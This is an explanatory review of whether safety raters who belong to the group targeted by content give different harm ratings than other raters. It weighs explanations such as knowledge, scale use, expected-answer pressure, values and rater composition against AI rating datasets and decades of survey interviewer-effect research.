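# Whether matching safety raters to affected groups changes harm judgments, and why

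## Matched raters and the possible reasons their harm ratings differ

Safety raters are people who judge whether a piece of content, or an AI model's reply, is harmful, toxic or against a rule. Each judgment is a *harm rating*. AI developers and dataset builders use harm ratings to train content filters and to measure how often a model gives harmful or rule-breaking replies. When the content concerns a particular group of people, such as migrants or disabled people, some developers have raters from that group judge it.

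The *target group* is the group that the content is about or attacks. A *matched rater* belongs to it and an *unmatched rater* does not; papers often call them "in-group" and "out-group" raters. The *matching gap*, whatever its cause, is the difference between matched and unmatched raters' average ratings of the same content. The gap may arise because matched raters know more about what the content means or use the rating scale differently. One set of raters may be giving the answers they think are wanted. The two sets may also hold different values, or differ in age, politics or another trait that correlates with group membership.

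If matched raters give higher harm ratings because they are better informed, a developer has good reason to rely on them. But if they give higher ratings because they use the top of the scale more freely, relying on them only raises every score.

### What raters do and why developers match them

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a large rating exercise at Google DeepMind. In January 2024, 225 people tried to get a language model to break the rules of a content policy, a practice known as red teaming. In a separate task, 286 people rated the resulting 8,360 dialogues. Two raters read each dialogue, placed it on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and wrote their reasons. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third rater read both sets of reasons and gave a separate judgment. When an attack targeted people of a certain race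 or gender, the raters normally came from that group. Similarly, medical professionals rated the medical dialogues.

Weidinger and colleagues deliberately draw a parallel with doctors, treating lived experience as a form of expertise on hate speech and stereotypes about one's own group. They also argue that affected communities are more legitimate judges of offences against them.

Evidence affects these claims differently. The claim about expertise is factual, and it is false if matched raters notice nothing that others miss. The claim about legitimacy is about whose judgment ought to count, so it could hold even if everyone understood the content equally well. But it doesn't justify preserving a difference in ratings that comes only from how people use a four-point scale.

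*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,448 prompts from six Asia-Pacific countries, each pairing a short text with a picture. It uses culturally matched ratings of the models' replies as the ground truth. In one prompt, a user asks whether to give something as a present, and the picture shows a clock. That gift is taboo in Chinese-speaking settings because the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost like the one for attending a funeral. A rater who has never heard of the taboo has no way to see the problem.

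The clock example is a good reason to ask local people. But a dataset that defines matched ratings as correct cannot test whether matched raters are better informed, because any disagreement is counted as the unmatched rater's mistake.

### One post, two scores

For *Activating the Annotator*, a study of ambiguous hate speech, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) chose posts that contain no slurs and pass for ordinary opinion but borrow their framing from exclusionary communities. One post was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Someone with direct experience of the target group would plausibly read such posts differently. Raters scored each post on a five-point scale, where 1 is "not harmful", 3 is "ambiguous", 4 is "likely harmful" and 5 is "clearly harmful".

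Suppose that migrants give the post an average of 4 and that people born in the country give it a 3.

**Knowledge.** Some migrants may have heard this line from people who wanted them gone. To them "recognizable" means "without people like you", while another reader thinks of new apartment blocks. In that case, the unmatched raters are no less concerned about hostility to migrants but understand the sentence differently. Weidinger and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their raters' written reasons. Matched raters more often objected when a dialogue only alluded to their group.

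**Scale use.** Alternatively, all the raters may understand the post the same way and find it equally troubling, but migrants rate it 4 and the others rate it 3. A *response style* is a habit of using a scale in a certain way, such as choosing its extremes, whatever the content. *Severity* is a rater's tendency to give high harm ratings to all content. Individual raters do differ in severity. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of disability harms in language models, four raters' median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99). Four raters are too few to tell us much about groups, though. Each of them also gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability, which differences in severity would not produce.

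Matched raters may give the answer they think is expected. *Social desirability* is the tendency to give answers that make one look good to others. Jann, Krumpal and Wolter (2019), in *Social Desirability Bias in Surveys*, attribute it to fear of the possible consequences of breaking a social norm or of disclosure. A *demand characteristic* is a cue in a study that tells participants which answer is expected. A migrant who learns that the researchers specifically recruited migrants may conclude that they hope to hear about harm, and so choose a rating of 4 instead of 3.

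Unmatched raters can also feel pressure, and it can raise their ratings. Someone born in the country who privately thinks the post deserves a 2 may answer 3 to avoid seeming prejudiced. There is some survey evidence for this kind of pressure. *The Impact of Social Desirability Pressures on Whites' Endorsement of Racial Stereotypes* reports that white Americans in a 2008 election study expressed slightly more negative views of Black people when they answered confidentially on a computer than when they later answered an interviewer aloud. But this difference may have had little to do with hiding prejudice. The manuscript of the same study, *Social Desirability in Stereotype Measures*, adds that their views of white people were also more negative on the computer, by a similar amount, and that the private answers had no more predictive value than the spoken ones.

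The direction of a gap therefore proves little. If the private scores for the hometown post were 4 and 2, pressure on the unmatched raters has halved the gap. If they were 3 and 3, pressure on the migrants has created all of it. Munir and colleagues faced a related ambiguity when raters who first talked with a chatbot about their own experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, against 2.78 for raters who had no such conversation. The researchers wrote that the rise, taken alone, was equally consistent with meanings the conversation had brought to light and with a demand characteristic.

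**Values and stakes.** Two people can agree on what the post means, use the scale identically and answer honestly, and still disagree about how harmful it is. A migrant has more to lose if the sentiment spreads, or may give exclusion more weight relative to free expression. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by their own values. Those with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Race and sexual orientation were not among the main predictors, although non-straight raters did report more experience of online toxicity. An apparent effect of group membership might therefore come from experiences that only some members have had. The study did not test matching, because its prompts covered AI harms in general. The raters' traits by themselves also explained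 only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

A **composition effect** is a difference that arises because different people took part, not because anyone changed an answer. Raters choose their jobs. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, give the example of a cyclist who is tired of cars in the bike lane, and so is more likely to accept a job labelling parking violations and to see violations where others see none. Migrants who sign up to rate hate speech may likewise be younger than migrants in general, or angrier about hate speech. Kim, Krosnick and Lelkes, in *Race of Interviewer Effects in Telephone Surveys*, found that differences in who agreed to take part accounted for 78% of a small gap that looked like respondents adjusting their answers to the interviewer's race.

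Composition is especially hard to rule out in a study of matching because matched and unmatched raters always differ in ways other than group membership. A polling firm can in principle assign respondents to interviewers at random, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to be migrants. The five causes can also act together, so a one-point gap could come partly from each.

### The comparison with surveys and its limit

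Survey researchers have worked on a related problem since the 1940s. An *interviewer effect* is a difference in recorded survey answers that depends on who the interviewer is. Eckman and colleagues argue that labelling data is enough like answering a survey for the older field's theories to carry over. They use a standard model in which a respondent:

1. understands the question,
2. searches memory for relevant information,
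3. combines that information into an answer, and
4. fits the answer to the choices on offer.

Most of the explanations fit a step in this sequence. A migrant who knows the coded meaning of "recognizable" starts to differ from other raters while understanding the post or searching memory. Values affect how the rater then weighs that information. Scale habits affect the last step, as does deliberate editing, in which a rater reports a safer answer than the one they reached. A composition effect arises before the sequence begins, when people decide whether to take the job.

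Eckman and colleagues also note that interviewers influence answers about opinions more than answers about facts, because people often form an opinion only when someone asks for it. Harm ratings are mostly opinions, so they may be open to similar influence.

But surveys match the interviewer to the respondent, while annotation matches the rater, who is the one answering, to the content. Raters usually answer on a web page with no interviewer. The nearest counterpart to an interviewer is the *requester*, who commissions the ratings and writes the instructions. A rater may pick up cues from the wording of those instructions, the recruitment notice, or a guess about who will see the answers.

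(Eckman and colleagues also compare labellers to interviewers, since both go through the same question dozens of times and leave a personal mark on the data. That comparison suits severity. For the pull of an expected answer, the rater stands where the respondent stands.)

Survey results about the interviewer's race therefore cannot be applied directly to rater matching. If Black respondents answer differently when the interviewer is Black, the equivalent for harm ratings would be Black raters judging the same posts differently when the requester seems to be Black. Comparing Black and white raters of posts about Black people is a different experiment because it varies the race of the rater, not the requester.

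Survey firms also have a different purpose in matching interviewers to respondents, which is to put respondents at ease. According to what *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* calls social distance theory, people answer more readily and honestly when the interviewer resembles them. Matching a rater to content doesn't put the rater at ease, and it may add pressure if the rater knows the reason for the match. Even for surveys, the review *Interviewer effects in public health surveys* (2010) found "surprisingly little evidence" on whether matching improves response rates or the validity of answers.

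### Asking for a view and asking for a rule

A researcher can ask raters for their own opinions or ask them to apply a rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these the descriptive and the prescriptive approach. Disagreement may be what the researcher wants to record in the descriptive approach, but in the prescriptive approach it means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate.

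The researchers split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| What the group received | Kappa |
|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 0.78 |
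| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 0.15 |

The last group had a rule in name, but its members agreed no more than people who were giving personal opinions. In other studies, a task that mentions "criteria" may still collect raters' own views.

Whether one rating can be more accurate than another depends on the task. If raters are asked how harmful they personally find the hometown post, 4 and 3 can both be correct. A rater may misread the post or click the wrong button, but there is no outside standard for the opinion itself. If raters are asked whether the post breaks a detailed policy against implying that migrants do not belong, some answers are better than others, and a migrant who recognises the implication could be more accurate. In either task, researchers can test whether raters know how hostile groups use a phrase, because that is a matter of fact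 even when the phrase's harmfulness is a matter of opinion.

An answer key makes two more measures possible. *Discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a rater tells harmful items from harmless look-alikes, separate from how readily the rater says "harmful". The *criterion* is how much evidence of harm a rater requires before calling an item harmful. A rater who flags 84% of harmful posts and 16% of the look-alikes has a d′ of about 2, as does one who flags 93% and 31%. The second rater catches more harmful posts only because of a lower criterion, which also produces more false alarms. Better knowledge should raise d′. A lower criterion is harder to interpret, since it could come from a habit in using the rating scale, a strong dislike of the content or a wish to please.

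### What should happen to the gap under each explanation

Researchers can't change who belongs to a group, but they can change what raters know, who seems to be requesting the ratings, and which posts appear. Telling all raters about a coded meaning also hints that the requester considers the post harmful, so some explanations should support a harmless reading. If the content is very clear, such as an open slur, every rater may give it a 5, and the gap then disappears regardless of its cause. To test whether the makeup of the rater groups explains the gap, researchers also need to compare matched and unmatched raters who are alike in other respects.

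| If the gap comes from | Everyone learns what the post may mean | The requester or audience changes | The content changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Unmatched raters move towards matched raters, and the gap shrinks | Little change | Large gap on coded posts, small on openly hostile ones; matched raters have a higher d′ |
| Scale use | Gap stays | Gap stays | Similar gap on posts about other groups or about no group; with a taste for extremes, it reverses on harmless posts |
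| The expected answer | Ratings move in whatever direction the information hints at | Gap shrinks, grows or reverses | Gap varies with how obvious the wanted answer is; harmless posts that mention the group may also score high |
| Values or stakes | Gap stays even when all agree on the meaning | Little change | Gap follows what raters care about, including hostile posts that everyone understands; a detailed rule narrows it |
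| Composition | Gap usually stays | Gap stays among the same raters, though a new invitation may attract different people | Gap follows the trait that separates the raters, such as age or politics, and shrinks among raters alike on that trait |

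## How much ratings differ in published comparisons

In several studies, matched and unmatched raters judged content about the matched raters' group. Most of these studies found a gap between the two average ratings, but it was usually small, and for some groups the unmatched raters gave higher scores. In some studies both kinds of rater judged the same items, while in others they mostly judged different ones. Some researchers told raters they were chosen for their identity.

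### Small averages and large disagreements

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), an early large comparison, sampled 25,500 comments from a defunct news-commenting platform. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people and a third neither. The raters came from three US pools: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool scored every comment for toxicity on a four-point scale and also for identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats.

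The researchers reported the gaps as odds ratios. The odds of a label are the chance that a rater applies it divided by the chance that the rater doesn't. An odds ratio below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Control pool compared with LGBTQ pool | Control pool compared with African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.986 (not statistically significant) |
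| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Most of these ratios are close to 1. If the LGBTQ pool marked half of the comments as identity attacks, a ratio of 0.905 would mean the control pool marked 47.5%. The ratios for threats are further from 1, but the pools' average threat scores differed by a point or more on fewer than 1% of comments.

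For toxicity, differences of at least a point were much more common, at about 12% of comments for each of the two identity pools. They went in each direction about equally often, so they mostly cancelled out in the average. One comment contained the words "he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". All the control raters called it toxic and none of the African American raters did. Another comment pointed out that a killer was Black and his victims white, and ended "Jus' sayin'". All the African American raters called it toxic and none of the control raters did. The control raters may have mistaken sarcasm about racism for racism in the first comment, and missed an insinuation in the second.

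But Goyal and colleagues took these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences. With only five raters per pool, chance alone will produce some large differences among 25,500 comments. The researchers did not report how often two pools from the *same* group would differ by a full point, so it is unknown how much of the 12% is due to identity.

They also found that 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the pools' averages were identical. However, the researchers had selected about two-thirds of the whole sample for such mentions, so 71% is only slightly more than one would expect if disagreement were unrelated to group-related content.

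Some features of the design could have made the gap look smaller than it is. The odds ratios cover all the comments, although only a third were chosen because they mentioned a given pool's group. Every rater also had to pass a screening test with 75% accuracy and saw explanations of their wrong answers, which may have taught all three pools a common standard. But the researchers told raters that their identity determined which pool they joined, and some may have guessed that the researchers were looking for a difference, which could have made the gap look larger.

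### A larger gap on hate speech

Weidinger and colleagues found a larger gap in their red-team dialogues from January 2024. Their raters judged whether a model had broken a stated rule. The comparison used dialogues in which the attacker had instructions to draw out hate speech or stereotypes about people of a certain race, gender or combination of the two. The researchers normally gave these dialogues to matched raters but deliberately gave some to unmatched ones. Only matched raters judged 59% of the dialogues, only unmatched raters judged 24%, and both kinds judged 17%.

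| Rule | Unmatched raters who found a violation | Matched raters who found a violation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% | 0.37 |
| Both rules together | 39% | 45% | 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the gap for hate speech is statistically significant and the gap for stereotypes is not.

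The combined figure for unmatched raters has an error or an unexplained difference in what it covers. A combined rate must lie between the two rates that make it up, so it should be 41%, but it is 39% in this table, 38% in a second table in the appendix, and 30% in the text. The matched figure is 45% in all three places. The combined gap is therefore 4, 6, 7 or 15 points, depending on which unmatched figure one uses. The separate rates for the two rules are safer to use, and the 15-point gap is almost certainly wrong.

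The matched raters chose "definitely broken" more often and "definitely not broken" less often. This looks like a general shift towards finding violations rather than a preference for extreme answers, which would have made both choices more common.

Even the 9-point gap on hate speech is hard to interpret. Only 17% of the dialogues had ratings from both matched and unmatched raters, so the comparison is mostly between different dialogues. Weidinger and colleagues do not explain how they chose the dialogues for unmatched raters. If those were milder, a gap would appear even if everyone judged alike. The dialogues rated by both groups would allow a better comparison, but the researchers did not report those results separately. They also pooled all the target groups, which included white people and men as well as Black people and women. Averaging over these groups could hide gaps in opposite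 directions.

The raters' written reasons suggest that matched and unmatched raters objected to different things, so matched raters were not simply harsher about everything. Matched raters more often found a violation when a dialogue contained a "positive" stereotype. Unmatched raters more often objected when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive statement, even if the model didn't endorse it. They were also more likely to cite a refusal or disclaimer as a reason for finding no violation. Weidinger and colleagues based these observations on a random sample of the reasons and gave no counts.

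The researchers also matched half of the *attackers* to the group they were attacking, because they expected people to be more familiar with stereotypes about their own group. Matched attackers made the model break the intended rule in 26% of attempts and unmatched attackers in 29%, which was not a significant difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that matched attackers know more about these stereotypes, since an attack can succeed or fail for many other reasons.

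### What the raters were told

In a page of instructions about identity groups, Weidinger and colleagues wrote to raters that they believed judging harm to a group is "best done by people who belong to that group". For example, they considered women best placed to judge harassment of women. They then told each rater which groups he or she seemed "best suited" to speak for, based on a survey of the rater's demographics.

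This is a fairly strong demand characteristic, because a woman who reads the page learns that the researchers are worried about harm to women and value her ability to recognize it.

Weidinger and colleagues do not say whether the deliberately mismatched raters also saw this page. If only the matched raters saw it, the difference in instructions, rather than identity, could account for some or all of the gap. If everyone saw it, a man rating a dialogue about women had just read that women were better placed to judge it, which might have made him less willing to report a violation. In both cases, the page could have widened the gap even if both groups noticed the same things.

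### Groups for which unmatched raters score higher

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, avoided the problem of different items by collecting three matched and three unmatched ratings for every post. Their 6,822 posts concern eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. A language model had written 2,520 of the posts for an earlier dataset. The other 4,302 show those posts inside invented Reddit discussions, some hostile and some harmless. The 828 raters, all in the United States, scored posts from 1 to 5 for harm to the group concerned.

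Suvarna and colleagues labeled posts with scores above 3 "toxic" and the rest "not toxic", and found that matched and unmatched raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Unmatched raters gave higher scores to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower scores to posts about Asian people. When the two groups disagreed on posts about Jewish people, the unmatched raters were more often the ones who called the post toxic. Disagreements on posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people were more evenly split.

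A developer who switched from unmatched to matched raters would therefore record less harm to women and more harm to Asian people. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that greater sensitivity towards some groups in the United States leads outsiders to overestimate harm. Outsiders may also be trying not to seem prejudiced.

The wording of the question is another possible cause. Raters judged how harmful a post was *to the group*. A lesbian rater can judge harm to the LGBTQ+ community partly from her own reaction, but a straight rater has to guess how other people would react. If straight raters overestimate that reaction, they can give a post a higher score than she does even when they personally find it less offensive.

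The 27.5% figure should also be compared with how often two matched panels disagree, which Suvarna and colleagues did not report. Individual raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for complete agreement, ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 across the eight groups. Small panels of such raters will often reach different verdicts whatever their identity. If every rater had a 70% chance of calling a certain post toxic, two panels of three people from the same group, each deciding by majority, would disagree 34% of the time. With a 90% chance, they would disagree 5% of the time. The differences in direction between groups are more informative than the total because chance alone would not consistently favour one side.

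The makeup of the rater groups may have contributed too. Men made up 90% of the Jewish raters, and Christians made up 97% of the Black raters. The researchers gave no such breakdown for the unmatched raters, so readers can't check whether they were similar to the matched raters in sex, religion or other traits.

The invented discussions reduced disagreement between matched and unmatched raters for posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mainly because unmatched raters more often saw no harm where matched raters did. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how much of the conversation raters can see.

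### When matched ratings are the answer key

Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when matched raters consider a post toxic and unmatched raters do not. They call the reverse "amplified harm". They recommend treating matched ratings as the gold standard, meaning the labels that count as correct.

As in *Pluralis v0.1*, treating the matched ratings as the standard makes every disagreement an error by the unmatched raters. Suppose that matched raters give a post about women an average harm rating of 2 and unmatched raters give it a 4. Under these definitions, the unmatched raters have amplified the harm. If the unmatched ratings were the standard, the matched raters would have missed it. The ratings are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which description is right. The definitions also mean that a matched rater can never miss or amplify harm, even by misreading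 the post.

The same problem affects the researchers' test of which labels produce a better content filter. They trained copies of a small language model on different sets of labels and tested the copies on 669 posts, treating the matched ratings as correct.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy on matched ratings |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Unmatched raters | 72.3% |
| All six raters | 74.9% |
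| Matched raters | 75.2% |

The test favoured the model trained on matched ratings, because the same kind of people supplied the test's answers. That model still beat the one trained on everyone's ratings by only 0.3 percentage points, or about two posts. It beat the one trained on unmatched ratings by about 19 posts. The choice of raters therefore made a modest difference in training this kind of filter.

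### Comparing many groups without an answer key

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of raters without assuming that either side was right. It used the existing Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 8,472 people gave 135,556 labels of "hate", "not hate" or "maybe" to 39,565 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. These raters judged posts about many groups, so they had less reason than the *STAR* raters to think that someone wanted their view as members of a particular group.

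For each group that appeared among both the raters and the targets, Giorgi and colleagues took the posts about that group. They paired every label from a member with every label that a non-member gave to the same post. Let *H* be the number of pairs in which the member gave the higher rating, *L* the number in which the member gave the lower one, and *N* the number of all pairs. They then calculated two measures:

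- **Intensity** = (*H* − *L*) / (*H* + *L*). It runs from −1, when members always give the lower rating in a disagreement, to +1, when they always give the higher one.
- **Prevalence** = (*H* + *L*) / *N*. It is the share of pairs that disagree at all.

Suppose that in 100 pairs, the member's rating is higher in 18, lower in 12 and the same in 70. Intensity is 6/30, or 0.2, and prevalence is 30/100, or 0.3. Multiplying the two gives (*H* − *L*) / *N*, which here is 0.06, so the pairs in which members gave the higher rating outnumber those in which they gave the lower one by 6 in every 100. Intensity is misleading by itself. If members gave the higher rating in 9 pairs out of 1,000 and the lower one in 1, intensity would be 0.8 even though the two sides agreed in 990 pairs.

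Members' ratings differed significantly from other people's for 16 of the 29 groups. They were higher for 10 and lower for 6. Intensity was mostly between −0.25 and 0.25. At 0.25, even if 40 of every 100 pairs disagreed, members would give the higher rating in only 10 more pairs than non-members would.

Some differences were larger. For transgender people, intensity was high and more than 40% of pairs disagreed. Seniors and Mormons also differed considerably from other raters when judging posts about their own groups. But only 60 raters were Mormon, 56 were Muslim and 37 were Hindu, so the lack of a significant result for a small group may simply reflect too little data. Giorgi and colleagues also accepted p-values of up to 0.1 after correcting for the large number of tests, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05.

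They describe members who gave higher ratings as "overestimating" hate, but only relative to other raters. They warn that no correct labels exist for these posts and that some of the higher ratings may reflect things that outsiders missed.

### Differences on content about other people

Groups of raters can also differ on content that isn't about them. Giorgi and colleagues compared each kind of rater with everyone else on posts about each kind of target, and found significant differences in 900 of 1,950 combinations, or 46%. The figure was only somewhat higher, 55%, for posts about the raters' own group, though this comparison is rough because some combinations had far more data than others. Older raters, for instance, tended to give higher ratings in general and younger raters lower ones, so a gap between seniors and others on posts about seniors might not come from matching the raters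 to the target.

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 people who resembled the US population in age, sex and race rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. They did not match raters to the comments' targets, so the study measured general differences between demographic groups. With other recorded traits held equal, Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white raters. People aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly.

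Pei and Jurgens found that Black raters scored comments about 0.3 points higher than white raters did, although the comments weren't chosen to be about any group. A similar gap on posts about Black people may therefore not be due to matching raters to the group discussed. To estimate the effect of matching, researchers can subtract the gap on other content from the gap on content about the group. If the gap were 0.5 points on posts about Black people and 0.3 points on unrelated posts, matching would account for 0.2 points.

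In an experiment reported in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), supporters and opponents of vaccination chose which comments to flag. Some saw comments aimed at their own side, and others saw equivalent comments aimed at the other side. Participants flagged 55.3% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 49.4% of the abuse aimed at the other. They rarely flagged criticism that wasn't abusive, but did so more often when it was aimed at their own side (2.8% versus 0.4%).

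Each camp was matched to some comments and unmatched to others, so the result can't be explained by supporters of vaccination being quicker to flag everything. The gap of about 6 points therefore seems to come from the match itself, and it did not differ significantly between the two camps. It may arise because people are more protective of their own side rather than because they know more. Flagging a comment also differs from rating its harm, because flagging is a request for the platform to act.

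### Size, direction and consistency

Converting percentages to odds ratios puts some of these results on the same scale. As before, a ratio below 1 means that unmatched raters were less likely than matched raters to report harm.

| Comparison | Odds ratio, unmatched to matched |
|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, hate speech | 0.69 |
| *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, abuse | 0.79 |
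| Weidinger and colleagues, stereotypes | 0.88 |
| Goyal and colleagues, identity attacks, LGBTQ pool | 0.91 |
| Goyal and colleagues, identity attacks, African American pool | 0.94 |

The study with the largest gap also had the strongest cue about the expected answer, and its two kinds of rater mostly saw different material. The smallest gaps come from the study that averaged over a lot of content about other people. When both kinds of rater see similar content, the typical effect of matching is probably between these extremes, at a few percentage points in how often raters report harm.

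The content being rated matters far more than the raters' traits. In Li and colleagues' study, features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in harm ratings, while raters' traits explained only 7%, even with interactions between traits included. An effect of matching is an interaction between a trait and the content. For example, being Muslim would matter more when the post is about Muslims. Li and colleagues found only small interactions of this general kind. Differences on particular items can still be large when the average is small, as they were for the news comments.

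The direction of the gap depends on the group, and studies conflict even on the same group. Black raters gave higher scores than white raters to general Reddit comments, but their toxicity ratings of news comments did not differ significantly from the control pool's. In *ModelCitizens*, they gave lower scores than unmatched raters to posts about Black people. The studies used different content, questions and comparison groups, any of which could explain the conflict. A developer cannot assume that a gap found in one dataset will appear in another.

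Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, found similar inconsistency in polarisation, where ratings of a comment cluster around separate points on the scale. They compared the polarisation of each group's ratings with that of random sets of the same number of people, with a score of 0 meaning no difference. African American raters scored −0.04 in one collection of chatbot conversations, 0.09 in another and 0.21 in a collection of online comments. The researchers interpret a positive score as a group that agrees internally but differs from others, and a negative score as a group that is itself divided. Under their printed formula, the signs would mean the opposite, so the correct reading is uncertain. Either way, the result for African American raters changed sign between datasets. The results for men and women were more consistent, with opposite signs in both datasets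 where the two were significant. The study tested the effect of raters' group membership, not of matching raters to the group a comment targets.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also warn against pooling comments, because groups can disagree in opposite directions on different comments. They estimate that reliable results require up to about 20 raters per comment. Goyal and colleagues had 15, *ModelCitizens* had six, and most *STAR* dialogues had two.

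Members of a group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which studies slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, criticises comparisons of in-group and out-group raters for treating each group as if it had a single view. It started from the hypothesis that members of the same community would agree little about text containing such slurs. Where agreement is low, three matched raters are a poor guide to their group's view of a post, and a different three could reverse the label.

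## What survey research found about the identity of the interviewer

A survey can change who asks the question while keeping the respondents similar, which a comparison of matched and unmatched raters cannot do. Most such surveys have varied the interviewer's race.

### Black respondents in Memphis, North Carolina and Detroit

In 1942 the National Opinion Research Center, a US polling institute, surveyed about 1,000 Black adults in Memphis, Tennessee. Half met a Black interviewer and half a white one. *Response Effects in Surveys* (Sudman and Bradburn, 1974) reprints the results. Of those with a Black interviewer, 35% said the army was unfair to Black people, compared with 11% of those with a white interviewer. When the interviewer was Black, 39% put winning the war ahead of democracy at home, compared with 62% when the interviewer was white. On sensitive questions, the difference between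 the two groups averaged about 15 percentage points.

Answers to some factual questions also differed. Respondents reported a car in the family in 20% of the interviews with Black interviewers and 13% of those with white ones. They may have thought it unwise to tell a white stranger about a car. But the two halves of the sample may also have differed slightly to begin with, since respondents with Black interviewers also reported a little more schooling.

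About twenty years later, Williams ran a similar study with 840 Black residents of North Carolina. Among those who spoke to a white interviewer, 24% disapproved of sit-ins, the protests against segregated lunch counters, compared with 15% of those who spoke to a Black interviewer. The two groups did not differ significantly on low-threat questions such as how often they went to church.

The best-known study was done in Detroit about a year after the riot of July 1967. Schuman's *Detroit Area Study, 1968* sampled Black households across the city and asked about contact with white people, militancy and community control. *The Effects of Black and White Interviewers on Black Responses in 1968* (Schuman and Converse, 1971) compared the answers that Black and white interviewers collected in about 500 interviews.

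| Answer | To white interviewers | To Black interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Most white people can be trusted | 35% | 7% |
| The 1967 disturbance was a step forward for Black rights | 30% | 54% |
| Respondent went to school with white students | 49% | 33% |
| Black people should be ready to use violence if peaceful methods fail | 23% | 23% |
| Respondent has taken part in a nonviolent civil rights protest | 25% | 25% |

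The interviewer's race had the largest effect on the question about trust, where it accounted for 12.5% of the variation in answers. Schuman and Converse then counted how many of their 130 questions had at least 2% of the variation explained by the interviewer's race. Of the 40 questions about racial opinions, 32% reached that threshold, compared with 3% of the 29 about other opinions. If a question splits people evenly, the answers to Black and white interviewers must differ by about 14 points to reach the threshold, so some of the questions below it may still have shifted by an amount that a pollster would care about.

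Sudman and Bradburn suggest that the trust question was open to influence because it is general and asks about an attitude, while the protest question asks about a specific action. Other results in the table don't fit this explanation well. Answers about readiness to use violence did not differ between Black and white interviewers, even though this is an attitude and a dangerous one to voice to a stranger. Answers about having had white classmates differed by 16 points, although the question is factual. The Black interviewers were also professionals while the white ones were students, so some of the differences may be due to experience or age.

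### White respondents and a Black candidate

In *White Respondents and Race-of-Interviewer Effects*, Hatchett and Schuman (1975) found that white respondents in the 1971 Detroit study expressed more support for interracial marriage and integrated schools when the interviewer was Black.

*Race-of-Interviewer Effects in a Preelection Poll* (Finkel, Guterbock and Borg, 1991) found a similar shift in how people said they would vote. Before Virginia's 1989 election for governor, white voters were 8 to 11 points more likely to tell a Black interviewer than a white one that they supported Douglas Wilder, the Black candidate. A shift that large can make a close race look like a comfortable lead. Earlier studies of presidential elections, which Sudman and Bradburn reviewed, had found no interviewer effects on voting preferences. But in those elections, an interviewer could infer little from a voter's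 choice about how the voter viewed the interviewer's race.

### Effects on questions about the interviewer's own trait

The main pattern is that an interviewer's visible trait mostly affects answers to questions about that trait. *Virtual Interviewers, Social Identities, and Survey Measurement Error* (Conrad, Schober and colleagues, 2020) lists eleven studies and counts the questions about race or ethnicity that showed an effect. The share ranges from 36% to 100%, with a median of 75%.

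These shares probably overstate how common the effects are. Sudman and Bradburn point out that researchers tend to publish significant differences and leave out the rest. The studies also use different thresholds for counting a question as affected. The list gives 21 affected questions out of 54 for Detroit, but on some of those 21 the interviewer's race accounted for as little as 1% of the variation. At the 2% threshold, there were about 15.

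Answers can vary with the interviewer's class as well as race. In an older study by Katz, 80% of union members told working-class interviewers that they favoured the closed shop, in which employers hire only union members. Only 67% said so to Gallup's regular interviewers. Among people outside unions, the figures were 38% and 36%.

*Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership* (Sundström and Stockemer, 2022) tested whether the interviewer's gender affected answers in the Afrobarometer, a series of face-to-face opinion surveys in Africa. About 53,000 people in 36 countries chose between the statement that men make better political leaders and should be elected rather than women, and the statement that women should have the same chance of being elected as men. Interviewers worked in mixed-gender teams and alternated between male and female respondents, so male and female interviewers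 should have reached similar people.

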